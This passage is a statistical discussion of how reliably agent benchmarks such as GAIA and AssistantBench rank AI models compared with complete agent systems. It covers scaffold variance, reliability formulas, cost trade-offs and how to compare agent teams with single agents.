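Take an invented benchmark where σ²ₘ, σ²ₘₜ and σ²ₘₛ are all 1. A variance of 1 on the log-odds scale means that a model one standard deviation above average would solve 73% of the tasks that an average model solves half the time. The residual is 3.29, which is π²/3, the fixed value for a pass-or-fail equation of this type. With 165 tasks and 2 scaffolds,

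R = 1 / ( 1 + 1/165 + 1/2 + 3.29/330 ) = 0.66

Almost all the error comes from the 1/2 term, the mismatch between models and scaffolds averaged over only two scaffolds. Using infinitely many tasks would remove the two small terms but raise reliability only to 0.67, whereas testing the same 165 tasks in six scaffolds would raise it to 0.85.

With 55 tasks and 6 scaffolds, reliability is 0.84. Each model still makes 330 attempts, so the extra expense comes from building or adapting four more scaffolds.

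In a ranking of complete systems, by contrast, a good fit between model and scaffold counts as signal. Suppose the variance between scaffolds and the variance from scaffolds suiting particular tasks are also 1. The signal is then 3, with 1 each from models, scaffolds and their fit. The error is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/165, or 0.03, so reliability is 0.99. The same data can therefore rank systems almost perfectly even though they rank models rather poorly.

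### Reliable rankings of systems, unreliable rankings of models

The real results follow this pattern. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for underlying models. The figures for GAIA and AssistantBench are:

| | GAIA | AssistantBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165 | 33 |
| Models | 21 | 18 |
| Reliability for complete systems | 0.990 | 0.935 |
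| Reliability for models | 0.318 | 0.182 |
| Reliability for models with unlimited tasks | 0.325 | 0.210 |

Adding more tasks would barely help. The largest possible gain on any of the nine benchmarks is 0.097, for the airline section of τ-bench, and the gain for GAIA would be only 0.007.

The model figures appear to describe rankings from a single scaffold, although both benchmarks had two. Hardy and colleagues also estimate inter-scaffold reliability, the correlation between models' scores in one scaffold and their scores in another on the same tasks. For GAIA, this estimate averages 0.333, almost the same as the average of 0.334 for a model ranking with unlimited tasks. The formula makes the two match only if nₛ is 1. With both scaffolds, the formula would give a reliability of about 0.48 for GAIA and 0.30 for AssistantBench. The leaderboard's model rankings are therefore probably more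 reliable than the published figures suggest, but still weak.

By the same arithmetic, spreading each model's 330 GAIA attempts over six scaffolds and 55 tasks would raise reliability from about 0.48 to 0.70. At the leaderboard's average GAIA cost, this design and the current one would each cost about $740 per model. The projection assumes that four more scaffolds would vary in the same way as the first two, and two scaffolds are weak evidence for that.

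Inter-scaffold reliability was lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151, which fits the near-zero correlation between SeeAct and Browser-Use. It was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852. The twelve pairs of CORE-Bench scores in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* have a correlation of about 0.73, so broadly the same models did better with either scaffold. One scaffold can be enough to rank models fairly well on some benchmarks, but a developer can't know which benchmarks those are until someone has tested at least two scaffolds on them.

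A benchmark can also rank models reliably while giving unreliable scores. If a new scaffold raises every model's score by 15 points, the ranking stays the same, but a model may rise above a safety or purchasing threshold. When Hardy and colleagues counted such shared shifts as error, reliability fell on all nine benchmarks and was close to zero on several.

### More benchmarks instead of more tasks

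To rank models on agent tasks in general, Hardy and colleagues recommend more benchmarks with fewer tasks each. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

They checked their combined model estimates against four outside benchmarks. The estimates matched the outside rankings better than a simple average of the leaderboard's scores did, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.79 versus 0.46. (Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.) The estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically significant.

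This advice is sensible for ranking models, but it could mislead someone choosing an architecture. In the Google and MIT study, the centralised team showed a large gain on finance and a large loss on planning. A designer needs to know about such differences, and an average over benchmarks would hide them.

### The same average from different tasks

A scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing how many. For example, two scaffolds using the same model might each solve 60 of 100 tasks, with 40 solved by both and another 20 solved only by each one. Their success rates would be identical, but their outcomes would differ on 40 tasks, and choosing the right scaffold for each task would raise the total solved to 80.

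One scaffold might be able to operate an interactive map, while another can't use the map but can run a program to process a table. Each would then solve some tasks that the other fails. Similarly, in the comparison of rebuilt teams, Jarvis answered 15 more GAIA questions correctly than ChatEval, but their outcomes differed on 51 questions.

Chance can also change which tasks an agent passes, as it does when the same agent runs twice. The equation uses results from multiple models to separate chance from the scaffold's effect. If many models pass a task in one scaffold and fail it in the other, chance is an unlikely explanation.

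These are the average estimates of how the variance in outcomes divides up, on the log-odds scale:

| Source of variance | GAIA | AssistantBench |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | 28.0% | 33.1% |
| Scaffold | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| Model | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Fit between task and model | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| Fit between task and scaffold | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| Fit between model and scaffold | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Residual | 26.7% | 21.3% |

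Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that, across all nine benchmarks, the fit between task and scaffold varies more than the fit between task and model. The pattern holds on AssistantBench but is reversed on GAIA, where changing the model seems to affect which questions a system gets right more than changing the scaffold does.

A team and a single agent may have the same average score even if the team is much better at one kind of task. A designer who looks only at averages could miss this difference. If it holds on new tasks of that kind, it would be a good reason to route them to the team.

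### Two scaffolds are a small sample

The scaffold estimates in that table are fragile. GAIA and AssistantBench each had two scaffolds, which give little information about how much scaffolds vary in general. The analysis is Bayesian, so it combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values, and those assumptions matter more when data are scarce. When Hardy and colleagues fitted a version without the prior assumptions, the scaffold's share fell from 19.4% to 2.9% on GAIA and from 18.1% to zero on AssistantBench.

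The weak reliability of GAIA's model ranking doesn't depend on this choice. In the version without prior assumptions, the fit between model and scaffold still varied about twice as much as the models did. For AssistantBench, the estimates from that version showed no persistent differences between models. This is hard to believe, and 33 tasks were probably too few to detect them.

The intervals are correspondingly wide. For Online Mind2Web, the inter-scaffold reliability estimate is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so the two scaffolds' rankings could be nearly unrelated or agree moderately well. For CORE-Bench Hard, the interval is 0.631 to 0.947. The data are enough to distinguish the best of the nine benchmarks from the worst on this measure, but not to rank all nine.

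Many combinations are missing too:

| Benchmark | Models | Models run in both scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21 | 13 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 12 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 13 | 1 |

Only one or two models were run in both scaffolds, so there is almost no direct evidence of how changing the scaffold affects the ranking. The combined analysis fills such gaps using models and scaffolds that appear on several benchmarks. Nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, but 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one. The gaps are also not random, because some combinations were left out due to cost. If developers mainly skip expensive models in expensive scaffolds, the remaining combinations may not represent the ones they skipped.

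Reliability also depends on which models are in the ranking. In the invented example, doubling the variance between models raises reliability from 0.66 to 0.79 without any change to the benchmark. Adding a few very weak models would have that effect. The published GAIA figures describe one leaderboard at one time, and a ranking of the leading models in late 2026 could be less reliable if those models are closer together.

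The main limitation for studying agent teams is that none of the estimates isolates the effect of the number of agents or the way they communicate. SeeAct and Browser-Use differ in how the model perceives and controls a web page, and the general-purpose agent has its own tools, prompts and step limit. Hardy and colleagues also state that their data don't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

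Their method suggests how to test a general claim about teams. Suppose that, with the same model, scaffolds of one kind typically differ by 5 points because of their prompts and tools. Comparing one team with one single agent then has a margin of error of about 14 points from that source alone, however many tasks are used. Comparing six teams with six single agents would reduce it to about 6 points. A paper that concludes that teams in general beat single agents, or the reverse, needs several well-built examples of each, preferably with the same tools and token budget.
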